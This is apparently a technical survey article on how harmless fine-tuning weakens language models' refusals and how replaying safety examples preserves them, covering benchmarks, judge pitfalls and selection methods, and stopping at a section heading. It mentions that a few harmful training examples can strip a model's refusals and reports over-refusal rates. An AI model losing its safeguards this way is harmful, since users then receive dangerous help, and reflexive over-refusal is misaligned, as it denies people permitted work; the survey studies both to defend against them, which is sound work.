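# Replaying Safety Examples and Self-Generated Responses to Keep a Model's Refusals During Fine-Tuning

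## How fine-tuning weakens refusals, and how the loss is measured

Training a language model on a new task can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. This side effect is called refusal forgetting. For example, a company might take a chat model that reliably refuses requests for malware and train it to summarise customer conversations. The model gets better at summarising, but it also helps with malware more often than before. A developer who tests only the summaries won't notice. One family of defences mixes examples of safe behaviour into the new training data, which researchers call replay. Another has the model write part of its own training data.

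A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking tokens one at a time. Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which will continue almost any prompt, including harmful ones. Safety alignment is further training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, usually through example answers or rewards for answers that people prefer. Nearly everything below starts from the resulting aligned model.

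Supervised fine-tuning adapts a model to a task using pairs of a prompt and a target answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the target answer, where p is the probability the model gives a token after the prompt and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. Such low-probability tokens tend to change the weights most. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, typically with less than 1% as many parameters as the model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For next-token distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)) over all tokens v, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

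### Harmless data, lost refusals

The first clear demonstration came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and then posed 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2's share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. The increases were somewhat smaller with Dolly (0.6% to 12.1%, and 4.5% to 23.9%). Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made things worse. Training on just ten deliberately harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 88.8%, but that is an attack rather than accidental forgetting. In a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety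 Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same researchers interpret their results as the removal of guardrails from behaviour already present in the models. The models had never trained on most of the harmful tasks they now performed.

Deployed models are usually fine-tuned more than once. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in sequence: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering school science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task and ran all six possible orders. Their baseline is task-only fine-tuning, which uses the task data with no safety measure added. They measured harmful compliance with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share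 of those requests with which the model complies.

Every order ended with a higher ASR than it began with. Averaged over the six, Mistral's ASR climbed from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's, which had started at only 5.8%, reached 33.5%. The spread between orders is wide, though, and much of it follows the task that came last. Each fine-tuned figure in this table is the mean of the two orders that end in that task, worked out from the results of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado:

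| Last task | Mistral-7B, final ASR | Llama-3-8B, final ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Python code | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| German summaries | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |

The harm from training on science questions depends on the tasks that came before. When Llama trained on them first, its ASR reached only 10.4%, but they did much more harm to a model whose refusals two earlier tasks had already weakened. A later task can also lower ASR. In one order, Mistral's fell from 72.9% after two tasks to 57.9% after the third, which was code. ASR can rise even when the task stays the same. Three successive portions of code data alone, a third as much training in total, raised it by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. A developer who tests safety after a single task therefore learns little about how safe the model will be at the end of a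 sequence. The increase also varies by model, and the ASR of Google's Gemma-2-9B rose only from 2.1% to a mean of 8.5%.

The same runs also reduced unwanted refusals. Aligned models refuse some harmless requests because they look risky, and the over-refusal rate is the share of such requests that a model refuses. On OR-Bench-hard, a collection of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult in this way, Llama's rate fell from 72.4% to 12.3% and Mistral's from 13.0% to 4.0%. Llama had not become better at telling requests that only look risky from dangerous ones, because its compliance with dangerous requests rose nearly sixfold over the same training. The simplest reading is that fine-tuning weakened both wanted and unwanted refusals. Gemma fits this reading less neatly. In the one order with full results, its over-refusal rate fell from 79.0% to 60.6% on OR-Bench-hard but rose slightly on a second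 test. Any defence that restores refusals has to avoid restoring the unwanted ones, which turns out to be hard.

### Why harmless training does this

One leading explanation is that alignment mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining already makes a language model likely to continue such an opening with a refusal, so alignment training can get most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens. As this explanation predicts, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models, measured token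 by token along harmful answers, is high at the start and much lower afterwards. The shallowness seems to come from the training recipe and to be avoidable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordering the training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues offers a hypothesis for how harmless data, such as a summarisation dataset, could disturb the first tokens of refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat also opens its ordinary answers with stock phrases ("Sure, I'd be happy to help!"), whereas task data usually go straight to the answer. The aligned model therefore gives the opening tokens of the task answers very low probability, so the gradients at those positions are large, and the resulting updates also affect the openings of refusals. The timing is consistent with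 this hypothesis, since training on Samsum, a set of dialogues with summaries, raised ASR from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten gradient steps but only to 25.5% after more than 600. However, one of the paper's own experiments is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis.

That experiment used a modified loss that holds the model near its aligned starting point. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by a weight, 2σ(βΔ), where σ is the sigmoid function and Δ is the aligned model's log-probability for the token minus the current model's. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as training raises the token's probability above the aligned model's. A larger β makes it shrink sooner. With a large β on the first five tokens and a small one (0.1) on the rest, Samsum training ended at an ASR of 3.2%, against 23.4% for the ordinary loss. But using the small β at every position gave almost the same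 result, 3.9%. On a task of writing database queries, the two settings gave 3.2% and 3.3%, against 15.4% for the ordinary loss. Extra protection for the first tokens therefore made little difference on these two harmless tasks, though with harmful training data the ASR was 4.6% with it and 86.2% without it. The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over their first ten steps, which the researchers found useful on its own and which would weaken the early steps that do the damage. The early-token account is therefore well supported when the training data are harmful, but only plausible when harmless data weaken refusals by accident.

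The other leading explanation concerns whole answers. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that forgetting comes from the gap between the answers in the task data and the answers the model would have written itself. On this account, a wider gap requires larger changes to the model's weights, which disrupt more of its existing behaviour. When Yang and colleagues replaced more of the task answers with versions in the model's own words, the model forgot less. However, they measured how far a model had shifted by comparing its answers to harmful requests before and after training. A model that stops refusing will show such a shift almost by definition, so this part of the evidence is less independent than it looks. The accompanying losses they report in arithmetic and general helpfulness don't have this problem.

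*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner test. A Llama model with one billion parameters answered the questions in Dolly and Alpaca and was then trained on its own answers, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. It complied with harmful requests far less often than after training on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, harmful compliance fell below its starting level after one pass through the data, then ended slightly above it. So the main cause of the lost safety is the unfamiliar answers, rather than LoRA, numerical compression or weight updates in themselves.

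*RL's Razor* (2025), which studies forgetting more broadly, reports that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. It also reports that training on the model's current outputs reaches the same task performance with less divergence. However, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that training on answers from the initial model alone was not enough to prevent forgetting, while regenerating the answers at every pass could reduce it substantially. Training a model on its own answers therefore probably helps, but answers generated only once may become less effective as the model changes.

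The two explanations overlap, because task answers that lack an opening like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" differ from the model's own answers in that respect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations from earlier work, including that training overwrites a small set of safety-critical parameters, that it pulls the model back towards behaviour from the much larger pretraining data, and that the task data resembles the alignment data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) examines why training on an unrelated task weakens safety even though its updates start out nearly at right angles to the directions in weight space that matter for safety. A first-order analysis wrongly predicts that such training is harmless, which helps explain why methods that only avoid those directions fail in practice.

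### Replay

Researchers knew about this kind of forgetting, which they call catastrophic forgetting, long before chat models existed. A neural network that learns one task and then trains on a second tends to lose the first abruptly. A simple remedy is to keep training on some of the old examples alongside the new ones. In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins studied this method, called rehearsal, and proposed another, pseudorehearsal, for when the old examples are no longer available. Pseudorehearsal feeds random inputs to the trained network, records its outputs, and uses those input-output pairs in place of the lost data.

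Shin and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, replaced the random inputs with realistic ones. Alongside the network that solves the tasks (the solver), they trained a second network (the generator) to imitate past inputs. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces imitation inputs from earlier tasks, and the old solver labels them. A new generator and solver then train on a mixture of these examples and the new task's data. The method doesn't require storing real past data, which also makes it useful where privacy rules forbid doing so.

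A developer who fine-tunes an open model today often lacks the data used to align it, which is the position Robins described. Meta, for instance, published the weights of Llama-2-Chat but not its alignment data. The developer can borrow safety examples from a public collection or have a model write them, which is called generated replay. Generated replay is unusually convenient with a language model because the same model can write the examples and perform the task. Either way, the examples form a replay buffer, a fixed set that is mixed with the task data during training. The buffer's size should be judged relative to the amount of task data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay runs used 500 safety examples with 5,000 task examples, a replay share of 9.1%. Those runs cut ASR by very different amounts depending on the loss.

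A small buffer of safety examples may be enough to preserve refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that harmless training leaves the model's internal representations of harmfulness largely intact but disrupts a narrow pathway that turns them into refusals. In their experiments, 100 harmless examples were enough to disrupt it. Rebuilding this pathway should take much less data than teaching a model from scratch what counts as harmful, which is how Guo and colleagues explain why a few safety examples can restore refusals.

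### What to measure

A practitioner needs the ASR, the over-refusal rate and a score on the new task for both the starting model and the fine-tuned one. People tend to skip the starting model. Mistral-7B complied with 52.1% of HarmBench requests before fine-tuning, so a final ASR of 50% would mean that its behaviour had been preserved but its safety was still poor. Llama-3-8B refused nearly three quarters of the OR-Bench-hard prompts before fine-tuning, and a method that preserves its behaviour will also preserve this over-refusal. The system prompt, the standing instruction placed before every conversation, has to stay the same in both tests because changing it alone shifts the measured harm. Qi and colleagues held it constant in 2023 for this reason.

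HarmBench supplies the harmful requests, covering areas such as cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took the 320 plain requests in its test portion and dropped those about copyright, leaving 240. A classifier (a language model trained specifically for this judgment) labels each answer harmful or not. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench has a separate set of toxic prompts and a "hard" subset of roughly a thousand harmless prompts that models are prone to refuse, from which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado sampled 500. An over-refusal rate means little without the name of the test, because Llama before fine-tuning refused 4.8% of the safe XSTest prompts and 72.4% of the OR-Bench-hard ones.

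With 240 requests, the sampling error is about ±6 percentage points for an ASR near 50% and about ±3 points for one near 6%. Differences smaller than this may be due to chance, even before considering subtler problems.

### How the numbers mislead

The simplest way to judge answers is to search each one for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count it as safe if one appears. This works tolerably well on a chat model that hasn't been fine-tuned, because its refusals are formulaic, but fine-tuning changes their wording. One of the models that Fraser and colleagues trained answered a request for abuse of foreign students by telling the user to be ashamed. Their classifier correctly labelled this as a refusal, but a phrase list would likely miss it. The size of the resulting error is hard to determine. Yang and colleagues, who relied on keywords, report that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K,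 a set of school arithmetic problems, cut its safe answers from 99.81% to 82.12%, which leaves about 18% unsafe. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues reports an ASR of 3.3% for the same model and dataset, with GPT-4 as judge. The test requests and training settings also differed, and Qi and colleagues counted only answers that GPT-4 gave the most harmful grade, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the choice of judge. Still, comparing a keyword figure from one paper with a classifier figure from another is not a reliable way to compare safety.

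Classifier judges make a different error: they can label useless answers unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small open models on five harmless datasets and had Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, label the answers to 1,840 safety prompts. One dataset was ARC, which consists of multiple-choice science questions whose target answers are single letters. After training on ARC, the share of the four-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers labelled unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model was also answering harmful requests with single letters, many of which Llama Guard had labelled unsafe. A reply of "C" to a request for bomb-making instructions contains no harmful information, so Llama Guard was counting the model's lost ability to hold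 a conversation as a loss of safety.

The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a judge that treats nonsense as harmless can give a high safety score to a model too damaged to give usable instructions. The task score can help detect this damage, as well as show that the fine-tuning worked. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by task accuracy, as a real developer would, and measuring the safety of the resulting model. They also recommend reporting the perplexity of its answers to safety prompts, which measures how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity can indicate gibberish. Task accuracy alone would not have caught the Qwen failure, since the same model answered 86.9% of its ARC questions correctly.

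Harmless fine-tuning for capabilities such as arithmetic does not always make a model less safe. The four-billion-parameter Qwen's harmfulness rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after arithmetic training, and to 14.2% after training on science problems with worked reasoning. It started out unusually unsafe, so it had room to improve. Both eight-billion-parameter models mostly ended close to where they began. Some results also depended on the benchmark or classifier used. An eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on arithmetic finished clearly safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another benchmark, although the same judge scored both. For the smallest Llama, Llama Guard's harmfulness rate fell during training, while a second classifier, which checks only whether the model complied, recorded an overall rise. Compliance and harm are different, so a paper should say which one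 it measures.

This does not overturn the sequential results, in which ASR rose in all twelve combinations of order and main model. Task-only fine-tuning also raised the mean ASR on three other sets of harmful requests. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado acknowledge that no human audited their judges' labels, and the evidence on forgetting in open models comes from small ones, here with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

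Measured safety loss also varies by chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of two models on each of two datasets five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes details such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, the one-billion-parameter Llama after four passes over Dolly, the share of harmful requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. When the models sampled their words at random, repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider than for the original model. A five-point difference between two defences, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Seed effects are not always so large. Over three seeds of one task order, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found standard deviations between 0.5 and 2.5 points, which were small compared with their main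 effects. Finding out which case applies requires repeating the training, and at least three seeds per condition seems a reasonable minimum.

The effect of fine-tuning is harder to measure in closed models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets through the company's interface, its harmfulness went down. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after training. If so, the result reflects the company's whole service, and even by repeating the test we would learn little about what fine-tuning did to the model.

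## Choosing which refusal examples to mix in

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first public collections of safety examples, which several later studies reuse. The researchers randomly selected 2,000 questions from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, for which hired workers had tried to provoke a chat model into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a safe answer to each question, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewrote each question as an instruction. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Each training example pairs an instruction with the answer to the original question.

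That last step introduced some errors, because an answer to a question doesn't always suit the instruction made from it. For example, one pair joins an instruction to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky with a reply that begins "No, robbery is illegal in Kentucky", which reads like an answer to a yes-or-no question. Training on this pair teaches the model to turn down a harmless request.

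Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether converting the safety questions to instructions helped. They trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus safety examples phrased as instructions, as the original questions, or as an even mix of the two. A separate model scored the answers for harm. The model trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than the one trained on instructions, while the mix protected about as well as instructions alone. Including both forms therefore seems safer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test requests used only a few phrasings. LLaMA 7B was also a base model with no refusals to lose, so the experiment measured how well it learned refusals from the data, which is only indirect evidence of how well such data preserves existing ones.

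Another result in the same paper suggests that refusals depend on how a request is worded. Even the model trained without safety examples usually answered safely when Bianchi and colleagues put "Do you think that" before a hateful claim, but it argued for the claim when told to.

### Selecting by behaviour and topic

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, examined which examples in this collection do the most good. A classifier called WildGuard sorted the pairs into four kinds:

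- refusals of harmful requests
- safe but compliant answers to harmful requests
- refusals of harmless requests
- ordinary answers to harmless requests

The researchers tested four kinds of examples by adding 50 of one kind at a time to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. This is unsurprising but worth checking, because collections described as "safe" contain all four kinds.

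They then combined this behavioural filter with methods for selecting examples on varied topics. A language model assigns each example to one or more harm categories, and the simplest method draws equally from each category. A second method converts every example into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), averages the embeddings in each category and picks the examples closest to that average. A third method doesn't need category labels for the safety examples, because it compares their embeddings with those of labelled examples from BeaverTails, a large public dataset of questions and answers, and picks the closest matches in each category.

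The main result, a 41% reduction in harm, appears to come from the third method with 100 refusals, where the average harm score (on a scale from 0 to 4) was 1.39, compared with 2.37 without safety examples. But 100 examples chosen at random already lowered the score to 1.84, a 22% reduction, so careful selection accounts for only about half of the improvement. The 1.39 also seems to rest on a single run, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44). The abstract gives the added data as 0.05%, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%.

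Drawing refusals equally from each category is the better-tested choice, because Pham and colleagues repeated it with different samples. With 150 examples, it scored 1.19, compared with 1.48 for random choice and 1.32 for topic variety without the refusal filter. With 100 examples, variety alone made almost no difference (1.82 against 1.84), but adding the filter brought the score to 1.59, so the filter looks like the more dependable part of the method. With 1,000 examples, the method was barely ahead of random choice (0.53 against 0.57), so selection matters mainly when the buffer is small.

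These figures come from Llama 2 7B, apparently the base version. The gains were smaller in absolute terms on models that had already learned to refuse. With 100 examples, selection lowered Llama 3 Instruct's score from 0.83 to 0.70. It lowered Mistral's score only from 0.72 to 0.70, a difference within the margin of error.

A developer can also repair poor examples instead of discarding them. Pham and colleagues took harmful requests from BeaverTails and had GPT-4o mini replace the unsafe answers with refusals, producing about 3,000 examples for roughly $0.70. At every sample size they tried, these refusals gave a lower ASR than random samples of the pairs labeled safe in BeaverTails.

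### Selecting what the model lacks

A category label doesn't depend on which model the developer is training, but a model that already refuses to explain burglary may learn little from another example of that refusal. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by giving three aligned models harmful requests from Aegis, another public safety dataset, and separating the requests each model refused from those it answered unsafely. They then paired every request with the same stock refusal for training. All three models had a lower ASR after training on the requests they had answered unsafely than after training on those they had refused. Since the training answers were identical, their quality can't explain the difference.

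The full method, DataRx, replaces this yes-or-no division with a score. It starts from 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests, covering 20 kinds of harm. The model reads each request with its answer, and at every layer the method records the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model has computed by the final token. Averaging these gives a refusal centre R and a compliance centre C for each layer. For any request and answer with hidden state h, the refusal score at that layer is

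cos(h, R) − cos(h, C),

where cos is cosine similarity, which is higher when two lists of numbers point in more similar directions. The method averages this score over all layers. It then scores each candidate request twice, once with the refusal stored in the dataset and once with the answer the model gives now. The stored refusal's score minus the score of the model's own answer measures how much refusal the example would add. The developer keeps the examples with the largest differences.

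Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven tasks, including arithmetic, medical questions, code and translation. They added one safety example per 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples. The table gives each model's ASR with safety examples from BeaverTails or Aegis, averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful requests. In the behaviour-aware row, the refusals are drawn equally from each harm category.

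| Safety examples | Llama, BeaverTails | Llama, Aegis | Qwen, BeaverTails | Qwen, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (task-only) | 20.2% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% | 50.1% | 13.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |
| Behaviour-aware | 27.9% | 6.0% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 71.7% | 32.9% |
| Rewritten to resemble the task | 20.5% | 6.1% | 17.7% | 9.6% | 72.6% | 30.1% |
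| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% | 12.3% | 4.6% | 62.4% | 30.0% |

The most striking comparison is on Llama with BeaverTails, 13.70% for DataRx against 59.23% for random choice. (Another table in the paper gives 17.19% for DataRx in what seems to be the same condition.) But random choice from BeaverTails made Llama far less safe than adding no safety examples, probably because many BeaverTails answers are not refusals. In one example that DataRx ranked near the bottom, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the stored "safe" answer goes along with the request. Random selection therefore mixed some harmful examples into the task data, and as few as ten can undo a model's refusals.

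DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, so the fairest comparison is with behaviour-aware sampling, which applies the same restriction. On Llama, the attack success rate is 27.9% with behaviour-aware sampling and 13.7% with DataRx when the examples come from BeaverTails. With Aegis, where even random selection works well, the rate falls only from 6.0% to 4.3%. A clean dataset matters more here than a clever selection method.

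Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested ranking examples by the stored refusal's score alone, ignoring the model's own answer. With BeaverTails, this gave Llama an ASR of 6.7%. Subtracting the score of the model's own answer, to find gaps in the model's safety, lowered the ASR to 3.2%, and it helped in all six combinations of model and dataset. On BeaverTails, though, much of the benefit seems to come from choosing unmistakable refusals.

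The score may also partly reflect style. One top-ranked example asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. Llama's own answer praised the question, then called defacement "not a good idea" and illegal, while the stored answer was a flat refusal. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe Llama's answer as containing harmful suggestions, but the part they print is mostly a warning. If blunt refusals score higher, selecting examples by score could also make a model more abrupt with harmless requests. In their experiments, lower ASR generally came with more over-refusal.

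Selecting the examples with the longest answers takes little compute but worked badly, giving Llama an ASR of 53.7% even with Aegis. Refusals tend to be short, so this rule probably selects answers that engage with the request.

### Filtering the task data

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) remove the task examples most likely to weaken refusals instead of adding safety examples. They measure how strongly each example affects the weights by the length of its gradient, ‖∇L‖, where L is the example's loss. Many examples with long gradients are questions with terse answers, where an aligned chat model would normally write more. This fits the earlier evidence on unfamiliar answers.

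In a first experiment, the researchers trained on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly. The aligned Qwen2.5-7B started with an ASR of 2.1%. This rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the longest gradients, 12.7% with a random 3,000, and 5.8% with the examples whose gradients were closest to the median length. The three selections ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B.

The method that works selects examples during training. For each batch, it computes every example's loss, discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, and computes gradients for the roughly two thirds that remain. It then trains on the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch. Training on examples with shorter gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

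Over a sequence of four tasks, the filter lowered average ASR from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama. Randomly sampling the task data also lowered ASR, to 31.1% on Qwen and 31.9% on Llama, so some of the filter's benefit may come from training on less data. Capping the size of the gradients, a common way to limit large updates, lowered Qwen's ASR only to 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of individual steps. With the filter, average task performance was about the same on Llama and somewhat higher on the two Qwen models.

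These methods place different demands on the developer:

| Method | What the developer must compute | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-aware sampling | A behaviour label and harm category for each candidate, and embeddings in some versions | The same refusals are useful for every model |
| DataRx | The model's own answer to each candidate request, and hidden states for that answer and the stored refusal | Distance from a small set of sample answers shows what the model lacks |
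| Gradient-based selection | The loss of each task example, and gradients for about two thirds of them | The task can be learned without the examples that pull hardest on the weights |

A developer needs to run behaviour-aware sampling only once for a given collection. They have to rerun DataRx for each model, although a pass over a few thousand candidates takes little compute compared with fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues estimate that gradient-based selection adds about 51% to the compute needed for training, and its assumption seems riskiest when the task itself calls for terse answers, as in classification. This method works on the task data, so a developer could combine it with either of the others.

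### Matching the examples to the rest of the data

Even a good refusal example may not help if its prompt looks nothing like the requests the model receives after fine-tuning. A model trained on arithmetic problems and one-line harmful instructions could learn to refuse the one-liners but answer any request that resembles an arithmetic problem, even a harmful one. *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rephrasing the safety examples in the format and style of the task data.

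Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to rewrite the examples. Rewriting gave a lower average ASR than random selection for all three models and both datasets (see the table above). The large gains with BeaverTails are hard to interpret, because a Llama model asked to rewrite a harmful answer may also have made it safer. Aegis gives a better idea of the effect of format, and the gains there were smaller, from 7.5% to 6.1% on Llama and from 13.8% to 9.6% on Qwen. These figures are averages, and when Qwen was trained on code, rewriting the Aegis examples raised its ASR from 3.2% to 18.6%.

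Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, show more directly that refusals depend on format. They varied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each user's request. Some templates include a safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but safe. Developers usually use the same template in training and deployment. When Lyu, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on arithmetic with a safety prompt and kept it afterwards, the model's ASR on 400 direct harmful requests rose from 0% to 18.1%. When they added the safety prompt only after training, the ASR was 1.1%. Arithmetic accuracy was then 30.0%, compared with 33.5% when they used the prompt throughout, but still far above its level before training.

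Fine-tuning seems to tie the new, less cautious behaviour to the template used in training, so the safety prompt keeps most of its effect if it was absent from that template. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism well. The same change of template lowered the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 27.0% to 4.5%, so the effect is not limited to Llama. Changing the template needs no extra data, and developers can use it alongside replay.

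They also tried it with replay, adding the 2,483 examples in the published version of Bianchi's collection to the arithmetic data. With the same template in training and use, the ASR on direct requests fell to 2.5% or less. The replay examples are also short, direct requests, so this was an easy test. Lyu and colleagues therefore wrote 100 prompts that begin like arithmetic problems and end with a harmful request. The original model complied with at most 4% of them. After fine-tuning with the safety examples, it complied with 12% to 14%, depending on the template. Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterwards reduced this to between 1% and 4%. All 100 prompts end with variations on one request, for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour, and each figure comes from a single training run. Even so, the results suggest that testing a replay buffer only on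 requests that resemble its contents can miss a serious loss of refusals.

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that refusals last longer when the original alignment data *doesn't* resemble the later task, which at first seems to contradict the advice above. They aligned base versions of Llama 2 themselves, using general conversations and refusals. They compared the hidden states of each safety example with those of the task data, then kept the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar or least similar examples, or a random selection of the same size. After training on dialogue summaries, the 13-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 80.3% of the time if its 5,000 refusals had resembled the task and 70.0% if they had not. Some of that gap may predate this training, since the models aligned on similar data were already less safe on average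 beforehand (16.7% against 10.3%).

The differences in the seven-billion-parameter model were smaller and less consistent. With 5,000 refusals, 39.0% of answers were harmful after summary training for similar data and 35.7% for dissimilar data. With 1,000 refusals and Alpaca as the task, random selection did worse than both similar and dissimilar selection. Replay had a much larger effect. When Hsiung and colleagues mixed Bianchi's examples into the summaries at a rate of 3%, harmful answers fell from 39.0% to 4.3% for similar data and from 35.7% to 2.0% for dissimilar data.

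The two recommendations can both be right because they concern different stages of training. The model trains on alignment data first, and a later task that resembles that data may overwrite what the model learned from it. The model trains on replay examples alongside the task data, so it can learn from refusals of harmful requests in the task's own format that the format alone is not a reason to comply. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here compares the two effects directly. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model can't change its alignment data, but can put some harmful requests in the task's format in the replay buffer alongside plain ones.

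### When another model's refusals backfire

Training on another model's answers to safety prompts can make a model less safe, even when the other model is strong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, wanted to improve refusals in languages other than English, where harmful requests succeed more often. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 safety prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller aligned models on its answers, without any task data. They then tested the models on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, including some languages that were not in the training set.

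All three models became less safe in the main run. The success rate of harmful prompts rose from 5.0% to 21.6% on Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9% on Llama-3-8B. The increases for Gemma and Qwen held across several random seeds, but the one for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma's rate also rose to 19.8% when the researchers trained all its weights, so the increase was not specific to LoRA. The rate for the larger Gemma-3-12B rose by 6.8 points.

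The most convincing explanation is that many of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions rather than refusals. They stayed just on the safe side of subjects such as controversial history or which of several replies would be unsafe. A language model judge classed 33.1% of the answers as these "boundary" discussions and 57.2% as simple refusals. After training on the simple refusals alone, Llama's rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, below their starting levels. A small model may copy the willingness to discuss a dangerous subject without the judgment that kept o1-mini's answers safe. That agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that plain refusals of harmful requests protect best. But the filtered training set was also much smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

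Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer two further explanations. One is that the smaller models amplified weaknesses in o1-mini, which itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, but they didn't test this. The other is catastrophic forgetting, and as evidence they cite losses in arithmetic, such as Llama's fall from 70.4% to 62.6%. But after training on simple refusals, Llama's safety improved while its arithmetic stayed just as poor (61.5%), so general forgetting can't fully explain the lost refusals.

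Simple refusals still more than doubled Gemma's rate, to 12.0%, and it is unclear why. Even o1-mini's plain refusals may differ too much from Gemma's own, since unfamiliar answers also caused most of the damage in Fraser and colleagues' test with task data.

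## Having the aligned model write the replay data

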